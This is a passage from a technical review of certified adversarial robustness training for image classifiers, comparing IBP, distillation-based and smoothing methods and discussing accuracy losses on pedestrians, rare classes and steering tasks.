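$P_t(x)$ is the teacher's set of probabilities for the unaltered image, and $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$ is the student's for the attacked image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they match.

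Training the student to copy the teacher's probabilities gives its margin a finite target. Ordinary adversarial training treats the label "pedestrian" as 100% certain, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum. If the teacher gives 90% to pedestrian and 10% to cyclist, the first term of AD-CERT is lowest when the margin is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ and rises if the margin grows further. Melis and colleagues suggest that this smoother target helps certified training. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't separate the target's effect from those of other differences between the methods.

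They also trained AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, with eight values of α between 0.05 and 0.0005. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy rose at first too, then dropped steeply. Setting α above the value where certified accuracy peaks therefore lowers both clean and certified accuracy, and the two trade off only below that value.

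The next table gives each method's clean accuracy before the slash and its certified accuracy after it. The first three rows come from CTBench, a code library and benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev released in 2025 to compare certified methods under common conditions. Melis and colleagues reproduce its figures. De Palma's rows are averages over six training runs. All the networks have essentially the same seven-layer design, known as CNN-7.

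| Method | Figures from | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CTBench | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | CTBench | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | CTBench | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-IBP | De Palma | 79.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 34.9 | 41.3 / 26.5 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
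| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

At 2/255, replacing pure IBP with a mixture of attack and bound raised clean accuracy by more than 10 points and certified accuracy by about 8. Distillation added less than 2 points to each. At 8/255, certified accuracy is almost the same in every row, and the best clean accuracy is only about 7 points above that of pure IBP.

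The table doesn't show which form of distillation is better. CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT on all three benchmarks, but lower certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own code, with their own teachers and the settings they used for AD-CERT. At 2/255 it reached 81.0% clean accuracy, close to De Palma's figure, but only 59.8% certified accuracy. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist might narrow the gap, and the two methods may be at different points on a similar trade-off curve.

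### The gap between teacher and student

Comparing a CC-Dist student with its teacher gives a fairly clean measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a network provably robust, because both have the same architecture and learned from the same images. De Palma tested four pairs. ImageNet64 is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The certified accuracies cover only the first 500 test images, because verifying the teachers takes so long.

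| Benchmark | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified (first 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
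| | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

At 2/255, the student misclassifies 18.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and the teacher 11.8%, so the student makes about 57% more mistakes. At 8/255, it makes about twice as many as the teacher. The teacher is also more accurate under attack on all four benchmarks, so the student's only advantage is that its robustness can be proved.

The teachers may be accurate in the worst case despite their low certified accuracy. At 2/255, the teacher's true worst-case accuracy could be between about 1% and 73%, while the student's is between about 64% and 71%. Certified training reduced this uncertainty from about 72 points to about 6.

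The TinyImageNet teacher is an exception, as it was certified on 17.4% of images despite having no certified training. Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about zero for their own TinyImageNet teacher, but they tested only ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Even if the true rate were 17.4%, ten randomly chosen images would all fail about 15% of the time. At such a small radius, part of the guarantee may be available without the accuracy loss from certified training.

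The 500-image figures are unreliable estimates of accuracy on the full test sets. On ImageNet64, the student's certified accuracy is 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on all 50,000. If the 500 were a random sample, the sampling error would typically be about 1.6 points, so they must be unusually hard images. On TinyImageNet, the student's certified accuracy is higher on the 500 images (32.6%) than on the full test set (27.88%). On CIFAR-10, the two figures agree closely.

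Distillation closes very little of the gap to the teacher's clean accuracy at the larger radius, 8/255. At 2/255, CC-IBP without a teacher averages 79.8%, about 8.4 points below the teacher, and CC-Dist recovers 1.8 of those points. At 8/255, CC-Dist recovers 1 point out of 24. It does better on TinyImageNet, recovering 2.5 points out of 6. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at 8/255.

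Melis and colleagues report a smaller gap of 19.9 points at 8/255, but its size depends on which teacher it is measured against. They compared against a teacher with 73.55% clean accuracy. Another adversarially trained teacher they used at the same radius had 78.95% clean accuracy and slightly better accuracy under attack. The gap would be 25 points against that teacher.

A comparison with adversarial training leaves out any accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. De Palma used standard training for the non-robust CNN-7 teachers described above but does not list their clean accuracy. The closest figure comes from Melis and colleagues, who trained a CNN-7 to copy a robust teacher's outputs on unaltered images only. It reached 89.9% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack at 2/255 was only 30.7%. Larger networks with standard training exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, as Mirman and colleagues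 note. Relative to that 95%, the total loss is at least 13 points at 2/255 and 40 points at 8/255, although some of it reflects the small size of CNN-7.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on how difficult the task is. On handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, Melis and colleagues certified 94.0% of test images at a radius of 0.3, almost ten times 8/255. Clean accuracy was 98.9%, only 0.6 points below the teacher's. Digits are white strokes on a black background, and changing a pixel by 0.3 cannot turn white into black or black into white. Detecting pedestrians in street scenes is much more like classifying photographs than reading digits, so the digit results give a carmaker little reason to expect a similarly small loss.

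### How tuning changes the published figures

Differences of one or two points between methods may come from tuning. CTBench reports 30.6% clean and 21.0% certified accuracy for SABR on TinyImageNet. De Palma retrained SABR with different settings and reached 41.1% clean and 26.5% certified accuracy. The clean accuracy gain of more than 10 points is about four times what distillation later added to SABR.

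CC-IBP also improved on TinyImageNet when De Palma lowered α from 0.01, the value used in the original work, to 0.003. Its clean accuracy reached 41.3%, compared with 38.7% for the best related loss in that work, and its certified accuracy was also slightly higher. Earlier researchers had lost clean accuracy by using a stronger bound than they needed.

Kaulen and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of each method from the effect of its tuning. For each method they looked for the Pareto front, the set of networks where neither clean nor certified accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. A search program used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, including α or its equivalent, the training radius, the learning rate and the length of each training phase. They ran 100 trials from each of three random starting points, or 300 per method and benchmark.

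Fully verifying every trial would have taken too long, so the search used quick bounds to estimate certified accuracy. It concentrated on networks above set minimums for clean and certified accuracy, such as 60% and 40% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues then ran a full verifier on a selection of the best networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

They compared IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, which uses the tighter CROWN bounds for the network's final output. Nearly all published results were worse than some network on the fronts they found. At 2/255, SABR beat its best earlier results by more than a point in both clean and certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about 2 points on both. At these small radii, SABR was generally the best choice for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

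At 8/255, by contrast, all four methods contributed networks to the combined front, and plain IBP was among the best choices for prioritizing clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. At 8/255, CC-Dist has only about 6 points more clean accuracy and 3 points more certified accuracy than the original IBP network of Gowal and colleagues.

Kaulen and colleagues criticize CTBench for tuning each method for certified accuracy, which made the guarantees look stronger than in earlier papers but sacrificed clean accuracy on some benchmarks. They confirm CTBench's finding that the methods converge on the same certified accuracy at 8/255, but find smaller differences in clean accuracy than its figures suggest. A carmaker who cares most about missed pedestrians should therefore not rely on CTBench alone to estimate how much clean accuracy is lost with certified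 training.

All of these comparisons share a more serious flaw. Researchers in this field usually choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, so those results no longer show how well the network will do on new images. De Palma acknowledges doing this, and Kaulen and colleagues did it in their main study to keep their results comparable. Suppose 300 networks all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 10,000 test images, luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the best of 300 independent scores would be just over 81%. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, so luck probably has a smaller effect than this, but many claimed improvements are no larger than that effect.

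To check, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. On the test images, the new fronts were worse than the originals at both radii and for every method. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If the networks in the repeat also trained on fewer images, that would explain some of the drop. Either way, 81.6% is probably an optimistic estimate of CC-Dist's accuracy on new photographs of the same kind.

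### Bigger networks and the limits of verification

Standard training usually benefits from a larger network, but for certified networks the difficulty of verification limits the gain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that runs competing verifiers on the same networks and that in 2026 included a set of tasks for certified training. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a wider network reportedly had higher clean accuracy than a narrower one (85.37% against 83.54%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). Verification reportedly ran out of time on 14.33% of cases for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one.

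If those timeout percentages are out of all test images, timeouts could explain the whole drop. Adding the unresolved images to the certified ones gives 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may be just as robust and only harder to verify. If so, a faster verifier would recover the certificates without lowering clean accuracy.

A longer time limit is unlikely to help as much. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 left their CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. The cut reduced total verification time for SABR at 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227.

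Changing the architecture has not solved the problem either. De Palma used CC-Dist at 2/255 to train PreActResNet18, a deeper design that does well in adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 81.6% for CNN-7. Its certified accuracy was 53.6%, though De Palma could verify it only with CROWN because the branch-and-bound program did not support the design. PreActResNet18 was no better as a teacher. On TinyImageNet, its clean accuracy was almost 4 points higher than the CNN-7 teacher's, but its student's was a point lower than that of the CNN-7 teacher's student.

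Transformers, the architecture behind many recent vision systems, are even harder to verify. The contest includes two for CIFAR-10, which the team behind the α,β-CROWN verifier deliberately made shallow and narrow. They have two and three layers, and Ladner and colleagues list their clean accuracies as 59.8% and 62.2%. The verification tasks use a radius of only 1/255. Both networks had mainly adversarial training, so most of their low accuracy probably comes from keeping them small enough to verify.

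### Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

A Lipschitz network needs no verifier because it limits how fast its output can change. If the network is 1-Lipschitz with respect to the largest pixel change, changing every pixel by up to ε changes each class score by at most ε. At worst, the top score falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε, so the answer cannot change if the top score leads by more than 2ε. For ε = 8/255, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the lead must exceed about 0.063. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network and a subtraction, and the guarantee is as absolute as one from branch and bound.

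The best-known design for pixel-by-pixel changes is SortNet, which replaces the usual weighted sums with distance calculations. De Palma and Melis et al. both quote its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified. That matches the clean accuracy of CC-Dist and adds 5 points of certified accuracy, and De Palma notes that additional generated training images can improve it. SortNet does much worse at small radii. At 2/255 it has 67.7% clean and 56.9% certified accuracy, and on TinyImageNet 25.7% and 18.2%. The limit on how much its output can change applies to every input, including the many where a small radius doesn't require it.

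Randomized smoothing works with almost any network, however large. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the underlying network, and is probabilistic because a finite number of noisy copies can give a misleading count.

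Smoothing also measures the size of a change differently, by its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. This makes pixel-by-pixel guarantees hard to obtain for large images. A standard ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each one by 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 3.0.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test images against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5, using a network with 67% clean accuracy. For perturbations of up to 3.0, they certified 12%, and clean accuracy was 44%. Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image and had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. At 30 frames a second, a car that certified every frame this way would have to run its network three million times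 a second. Later methods have improved on these results.

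## Why pedestrians and rare objects may lose more than the average

Published clean accuracy is an average over all test images, so it may fall only slightly even when accuracy on one class falls a lot. Suppose a test set has 1,000 objects, 50 of them pedestrians, and a standard network recognises 45 of the pedestrians. A certified network makes 20 more mistakes, so its overall accuracy is two points lower. If all 20 extra mistakes are on pedestrians, it recognises only 25 of them, and accuracy on pedestrians falls from 90% to 50%.

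The rarer a class is, the less its losses affect average accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so if overall accuracy falls by two points, no class can lose more than twenty points unless other classes improve. Street data are much less balanced. *ROD-Dataset* (Zandi, Azami and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of street obstacles with 40,195 labelled objects in 25 classes, of which only 255 are fire hydrants. On test images with the same mix, a detector could miss every hydrant and lose only about 0.6 points of overall recall.

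Adversarial training and randomized smoothing both reduce accuracy most on classes that were already difficult. Nobody appears to have published per-class results for image networks trained with IBP.

### How robust training moves the boundary

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, use a simple model to show how robust training can harm one class and help another. Two equally common classes form clouds of points with $d$ features each:

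$$\text{easy: } x \sim \mathcal N(-\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \text{hard: } x \sim \mathcal N(\theta,\ K^2\sigma^2 I), \qquad \theta = (\eta,\dots,\eta),\quad K>1.$$

The class centres are equally far from zero, but the hard class is $K$ times as spread out. The best linear classifier weights all features equally and compares their sum with a cut-off, so training only has to choose the cut-off.

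An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$ (less than $\eta$) does the most damage by pushing every point towards the other class. Minimising the worst-case error is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary error for two clouds whose centres are closer together, at $\pm(\eta-\epsilon)$. With one feature and $\sigma=1$, the best cut-off is

$$c(\eta) = -\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,\eta + K\sqrt{\frac{4\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}},$$

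and robust training uses $c(\eta-\epsilon)$ instead. Since $c$ rises as $\eta$ falls, the boundary moves towards the hard class. Once the clouds are closer together, the compact one has more points near the old boundary than the spread-out one, so moving the boundary saves more easy points than it loses hard ones.

The next table applies these formulas with $\eta=2$, $K=2$ and $\epsilon=1$, values chosen only for illustration. The cut-off moves from −0.34 to 0.24.

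| Error | Cut-off | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On unaltered points | Standard | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| On unaltered points | Robust | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Worst case | Standard | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Worst case | Robust | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

Robust training raises the average error on unaltered inputs by less than two percentage points, but it raises the hard class's error by almost seven. The hard class's error under attack also rises. The average worst-case error falls, as intended, but only because the easy class improves.

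Pedestrians are not obviously the hard class in this sense. They vary more than stop signs, but a detector mainly has to separate them from background, which varies even more. On this argument alone, robust training would cause more false alarms and fewer misses.

Rarity has the opposite effect. Suppose both clouds have the same spread, but background is 19 times as common as pedestrians. The best cut-off is then $\ln(19)/(2\eta)$, measured from the midpoint towards the pedestrians, and robust training again replaces $\eta$ with $\eta-\epsilon$. With the same illustrative values, the cut-off doubles from 0.74 to 1.47. The miss rate for pedestrians rises from 10% to 30%, while overall accuracy falls only from 99.2% to 98.5%.

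Simulations and experiments on long-tailed data, where a few classes are common and many are rare, support this. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) simulated two Gaussian classes, with one up to five times as common as the other. Accuracy on the rare class fell as the imbalance grew, under both standard and adversarial training. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) also finds that imbalance makes robustness uneven, and tries to rebalance training by choosing perturbations differently for each class. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021), Wu, Liu and colleagues combined adversarial training with existing methods for long-tailed data and found that accuracy on unaltered images was relatively easy to improve, but robustness was not. All three studies concern adversarial training, and there seems to be no comparable work on certified training.

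### Class-by-class results for adversarial training

Xu and colleagues also measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They trained the same architecture twice, once with standard training and once with adversarial training at 8/255. The table shows the error on unaltered images.

| Class | Standard | Adversarial | Rise in points | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 3.1 |
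| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 16.9 | 3.6 |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 14.6 | 3.4 |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The average accuracy loss is about 10 points, and four of the ten classes account for roughly 70% of the total loss. The training set has the same number of images for each class, so rarity can't explain the uneven loss.

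The last column suggests that cats lost the most points largely because they started with the most errors, which is a simpler explanation than a moving boundary. Adversarial training multiplied the error by roughly two to four in every class, and by more for cars than for cats. Xu and colleagues raise the possibility of this simpler explanation themselves, and offer the two-cloud model as evidence that it is incomplete. The practical conclusion for a carmaker is similar either way, since the objects to worry about are the ones a standard detector already misses most often.

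For *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues wrote down their experimental plan before running it, then compared many architectures on six datasets. Accuracy already differed between classes under standard training, and adversarial training usually widened the gaps. Different architectures were less accurate on the same classes, and changing the optimiser or learning rate made almost no difference, so the cause seems to lie in the images. They suggest that accuracy is low for classes that resemble another class, as cats and dogs do. In a street, a distant pedestrian may look like a post or a cyclist.

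*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) measures robustness separately for each class in 22 publicly available robust networks. Its score is based on how far the correct class leads the runner-up. The paper presents it as a certified lower bound on the change needed to alter the answer, but the networks themselves had adversarial training. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four. Two of the five ImageNet networks scored zero, to three decimal places, on at least one class.

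Shah and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their further conclusion that more robust networks have wider gaps between classes. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks have nearly the same accuracy under attack, 73.7% and 72.9%, but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488, and the gaps between their best and worst classes are 0.11 and 0.43. The score depends heavily on how confident a network is, so a more confident network will have a higher average and a wider gap even if it is no more robust. Relative inequality tends to be lower in the high-scoring networks. The finding about cats and dogs is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing scores between networks.

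### What is known about certified methods

The best class-by-class evidence for a certified method comes from randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with different amounts of noise. More noise allows larger certificates.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Worst class | Best class | Gap |
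|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 points |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 points |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 points |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 points |

Cats were again the worst class at both ends of the range. Xu and colleagues ran a smaller test of smoothing and found the same pattern, with high error on cats and dogs and low error on cars and ships.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of each class's decision region, the set of images that the network assigns to that class. Smoothing classifies each point by a vote among the points around it. If a region is small and enclosed, most of the votes near its edge come from outside, so the region shrinks. On a line, a class that occupies the interval from −1 to 1 disappears once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds about 1.5, because even the midpoint gets fewer than half its votes from inside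 the interval. If the images that a detector accepts as pedestrians form small pockets surrounded by background, smoothing would shrink them in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured those regions.

Training on noisy images reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Without this training, at a noise level of 0.5, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had zero accuracy and one class had 98%, so the network was giving almost every image the same label. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) provides a bound on the worst class's error and a training penalty meant to reduce that error.

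IBP doesn't take a vote, so the argument about shrinking regions doesn't apply to it directly. The one relevant result for IBP comes from *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021), which trained classifiers on online comments and certified them against word substitutions. IBP narrowed the gap in error rates between groups rather than widening it, with one measure of the gap falling from 0.508 to 0.184. Overall performance also fell, from 0.957 to 0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

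That result probably doesn't carry over to cameras. In a text model, if the permitted word substitutions include words associated with particular groups, the certificate pushes the network towards treating those groups alike. An image certificate has no such effect, because changing each pixel by 2/255 can't turn a child into an adult.

For images, the argument about IBP has to be indirect. Certified networks usually make more errors than adversarially trained ones, which *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) confirmed for most tasks on three image datasets. We can infer that the difficult classes probably lose the most again, as in the CIFAR-10 table, because the same classes so consistently come out worst.

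### People who are small, distant or hard to see

The average for a class can hide larger losses within it. For example, accuracy may fall far more on distant people in dark clothing than on pedestrians overall. No source here tests this on a certified detector, so the reasoning below is inferred from how the bounds work.

Contrast matters because the perturbation radius is the same for every pixel, however faint the object. At 8/255, a perturbation can darken a coat by 8 brightness steps and brighten the road behind it by 8, or the reverse, which removes up to 16 steps of contrast. A person who differs from the road by 100 steps would still differ by at least 84, but one who differs by 12 can vanish, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. At 2/255, the fainter person would keep at least 8 of the 12 steps.

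IBP would add a further, unnecessary loss. In the earlier example of the coat and the road, the feature was robust for any contrast above 0.2, but the interval bound required more than 0.4. Training would therefore weaken the feature because of people whose contrast lies between 0.2 and 0.4, even though no permitted change could hide them.

Small, distant pedestrians are at a disadvantage because a larger share of the evidence for them comes from their surroundings. Their size itself matters less, since a person who covers half as many pixels offers half the evidence but also gives the attacker half as many pixels to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pixel on a person adds 0.3 to the evidence, and 1,000 pixels of pavement and kerb around the person add 0.02 each, or 20 in total. A nearby person covering 3,000 pixels contributes 900, so the surroundings supply about 2% of the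 evidence. A distant person covering 30 pixels contributes 9, so the surroundings supply more than two thirds.

At a radius of 0.03 (about 8/255), changes to the surroundings can remove up to 30 units of evidence, more than the 20 that the surroundings contribute. Robust training therefore teaches the model to ignore the surroundings. The model then loses almost none of its evidence for the nearby person but most of its evidence for the distant one. The same applies to a partly hidden person, because fewer of their pixels are visible and the model relies more on context.

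Standard detectors already miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared 33 methods that are now dated and found higher miss rates for children in 27 of them. On average, the children's rate was 1.3 times the adults'. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight more recent detectors on four datasets. Miss rates were significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset combinations, with an average difference of 20.14%. The study also compared box sizes for children and adults, and for detected and undetected people, to see whether size explains the difference.

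In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on European street scenes and found that hiding a pedestrian's lower body reduces detection more than hiding the head or upper body. Parked cars hide the lower body. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest differences between poses and between kinds of occlusion.

These studies didn't examine robust training, but if certified training raises every group's miss rate by a similar factor, existing gaps will widen. For example, if hypothetical miss rates of 10% for adults and 13% for children both doubled, they would become 20% and 26%, and the gap would grow from three percentage points to six.

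A group can also be at risk when its current accuracy looks fine. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) measured how far images lie from the decision boundary, where a network changes its answer. In almost every dataset and network they tried, some classes or groups of people were closer to the boundary than others, a difference that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. Robust training tries to keep the boundary at least a fixed distance from each image, so the images closest to it are the most likely to end up on the wrong side.

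### What lowering the threshold can recover

An engineer whose certified detector misses too many pedestrians can lower the detection threshold. In the two-cloud model, this solves the problem completely because robust training changed only the threshold. Moving it back restores the standard classifier and its weaker worst-case performance.

Real networks lose more than that. Xu and colleagues add faint features to their model, like those in the example from Tsipras and colleagues. When robust training drops these features, error rises for both classes, and it rises more for the hard class. Changing the decision threshold cannot restore the information those features provided.

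Lowering the threshold then restores recall only by adding false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a standard detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians with 10 false alarms, while a certified detector finds 80 with the same number of false alarms. Lowering the certified detector's threshold until it also finds 90 raises its false alarms to 60 and reduces its precision from 89% to 60%. A planner that brakes for every box would then brake unnecessarily six times as often as with the standard detector.

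Comparing the two detectors therefore requires their full precision–recall curves, which show precision at every level of recall. If the curves coincide, certified training has only shifted the threshold, and the loss is easy to undo by adjusting it. Adjusting the threshold can't remove the loss if the certified detector's curve is lower throughout. The comparison should cover small, distant and partly hidden people separately, because a curve for all pedestrians averages over these groups and can hide larger losses in some of them.

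Some researchers already correct for the threshold when they compare certified classifiers. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) sets each two-class network's threshold so that both classes have about the same accuracy, and describes this as essential for a fair comparison. For randomized smoothing, the paper finds the right setting by trial and error because the threshold affects the vote only indirectly.

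Summarizing the precision-recall curve with one number can mislead. The usual summary is mean average precision, roughly the area under the curve averaged over classes. Zandi and colleagues tested six small detectors, and the one with the best mean average precision did not miss the fewest obstacles. They recommend using recall for each class.

Changing the threshold also changes which certificates hold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 preserves a certificate based on a proof that a pedestrian's score stays above 0.5, but not one based on a proof that an empty patch of road stays below 0.5, because that score could still be above 0.3.

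### Giving difficult classes more weight

Training can also count mistakes on some classes more heavily. Xu and colleagues start with an adversarially trained network and measure each class's error on held-out images. They give a larger weight to any class whose error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, such as five points, and then continue training. They use separate weights for errors on unaltered images and for boundary errors, where the network is right until an attack changes its answer.

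On CIFAR-10, this reduced the clean error of the worst class from 33.8% to 22.5%, while the average rose only from 15.5% to 16.0%. The error of the other nine classes must therefore have risen by at least 1.8 points on average. On a dataset of house numbers, the average error fell too, so this trade-off isn't always necessary.

When Xu and colleagues increased only the weight on boundary errors for deer, those errors fell but the clean error for deer rose. A carmaker that put extra weight on robustness for pedestrians could likewise end up with a detector that misses more of them in ordinary conditions.

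They also tried a larger training radius for the weak classes, which lowered the worst class's error under attack but raised average clean error by one or two points. With IBP, a larger radius looks like a poor choice for pedestrians because the loss of clean accuracy grows with the radius. A smaller radius, or a larger weight $\kappa$ on the clean term for images that contain people, would be more likely to protect recall, but would give pedestrians weaker or fewer certificates. Neither seems to have a published test on a detector. Existing certified methods with unequal weights, such as those in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) and, for smoothing, *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), mainly aim to strengthen the guarantee against the most harmful confusions.

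The weights are also harder to set for very rare objects, because they depend on measured errors. Xu and colleagues set aside 300 images per class to measure these errors, which is more than all the fire hydrants in Zandi and colleagues' collection. With only 20 examples set aside, a single extra miss changes the measured error by five percentage points, which alone is enough to trigger a larger weight.

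## What has been measured on driving tasks

Few experiments have used driving data, and their results are more mixed than those on image benchmarks. One steering network had a lower error with certified training than with standard training, but smoothing made one car detector fail in half of the simulated scenarios it had handled before. None of the experiments measured how many pedestrians a network finds.

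### Steering angle

In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the steering angle from a single road image. They used public driving data from Udacity, with colour images of 66 by 200 pixels, and wanted a proof that covered every rotation of up to 2° in either direction. A camera image rotates like this when the car leans or the camera sits slightly crooked.

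A rotation depends on one number, the angle, but it changes almost every pixel. A point at the left or right edge of these images is about 100 pixels from the centre, so a 2° rotation moves it by about 3.5 pixels. To keep the bounds tight, the method cuts the range of rotation angles into thin slices. For each slice, it finds the lowest and highest values each pixel can take and passes those limits through the network with IBP. The certified range of steering angles is the smallest interval that contains the outputs for all the slices.

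Checking every slice at every training step would take too long, so each step uses one random angle $\theta$ and one slice $\tilde\theta$ around it. The loss is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell\big(f(P(x,\theta)),y\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\frac{\ell\big(\underline f(P(x,\tilde\theta)),y\big)+\ell\big(\overline f(P(x,\tilde\theta)),y\big)}{2},$$

where $P$ rotates the image, $\underline f$ and $\overline f$ are the lower and upper limits on the predicted steering angle, and $\ell$ is the squared error. If the correct angle is 10° and the limits are 8° and 13°, the second term averages 4 and 9 to give 6.5. It reaches zero only when both limits equal the correct angle.

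The table compares this with standard training on randomly rotated images, with and without dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training to stop a network from memorising its examples.

| Training | Average error | Certified average error | Width of certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Standard with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

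Certified training produced a lower error than the first network, but its error was about 10% higher than the dropout network's. Yang and colleagues conclude that certified training improved accuracy while providing tight guarantees, but the improvement holds only relative to the first network. They suggest that the interval bounds helped because this task is prone to overfitting. A pedestrian detector trained on far more images would probably overfit less and benefit less from the bounds.

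The certified error is close to the ordinary error plus half the width of the certified range, so the permitted rotations can add only about 2.7° to the average error. For the other two networks, the bounds cover almost every steering angle from −90° to 90°. Those networks may be just as stable in practice, but the bounds are too wide to prove it.

The small loss of accuracy is probably due largely to the kind of change. Here a single angle determines how all 39,600 pixel values in each image change, whereas a radius of 2/255 would let each value change independently. Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that rotation guarantees can come with little loss of accuracy. For rotations of up to 10°, certified training reached 80.5% clean accuracy and 63.2% certified accuracy. Adversarial training with rotated images reached 71.2% clean accuracy, and a slower verifier certified 65% of a sample of 100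 images. As with the image benchmarks, a comparison with adversarial training doesn't measure the loss relative to standard training.

### Lane position

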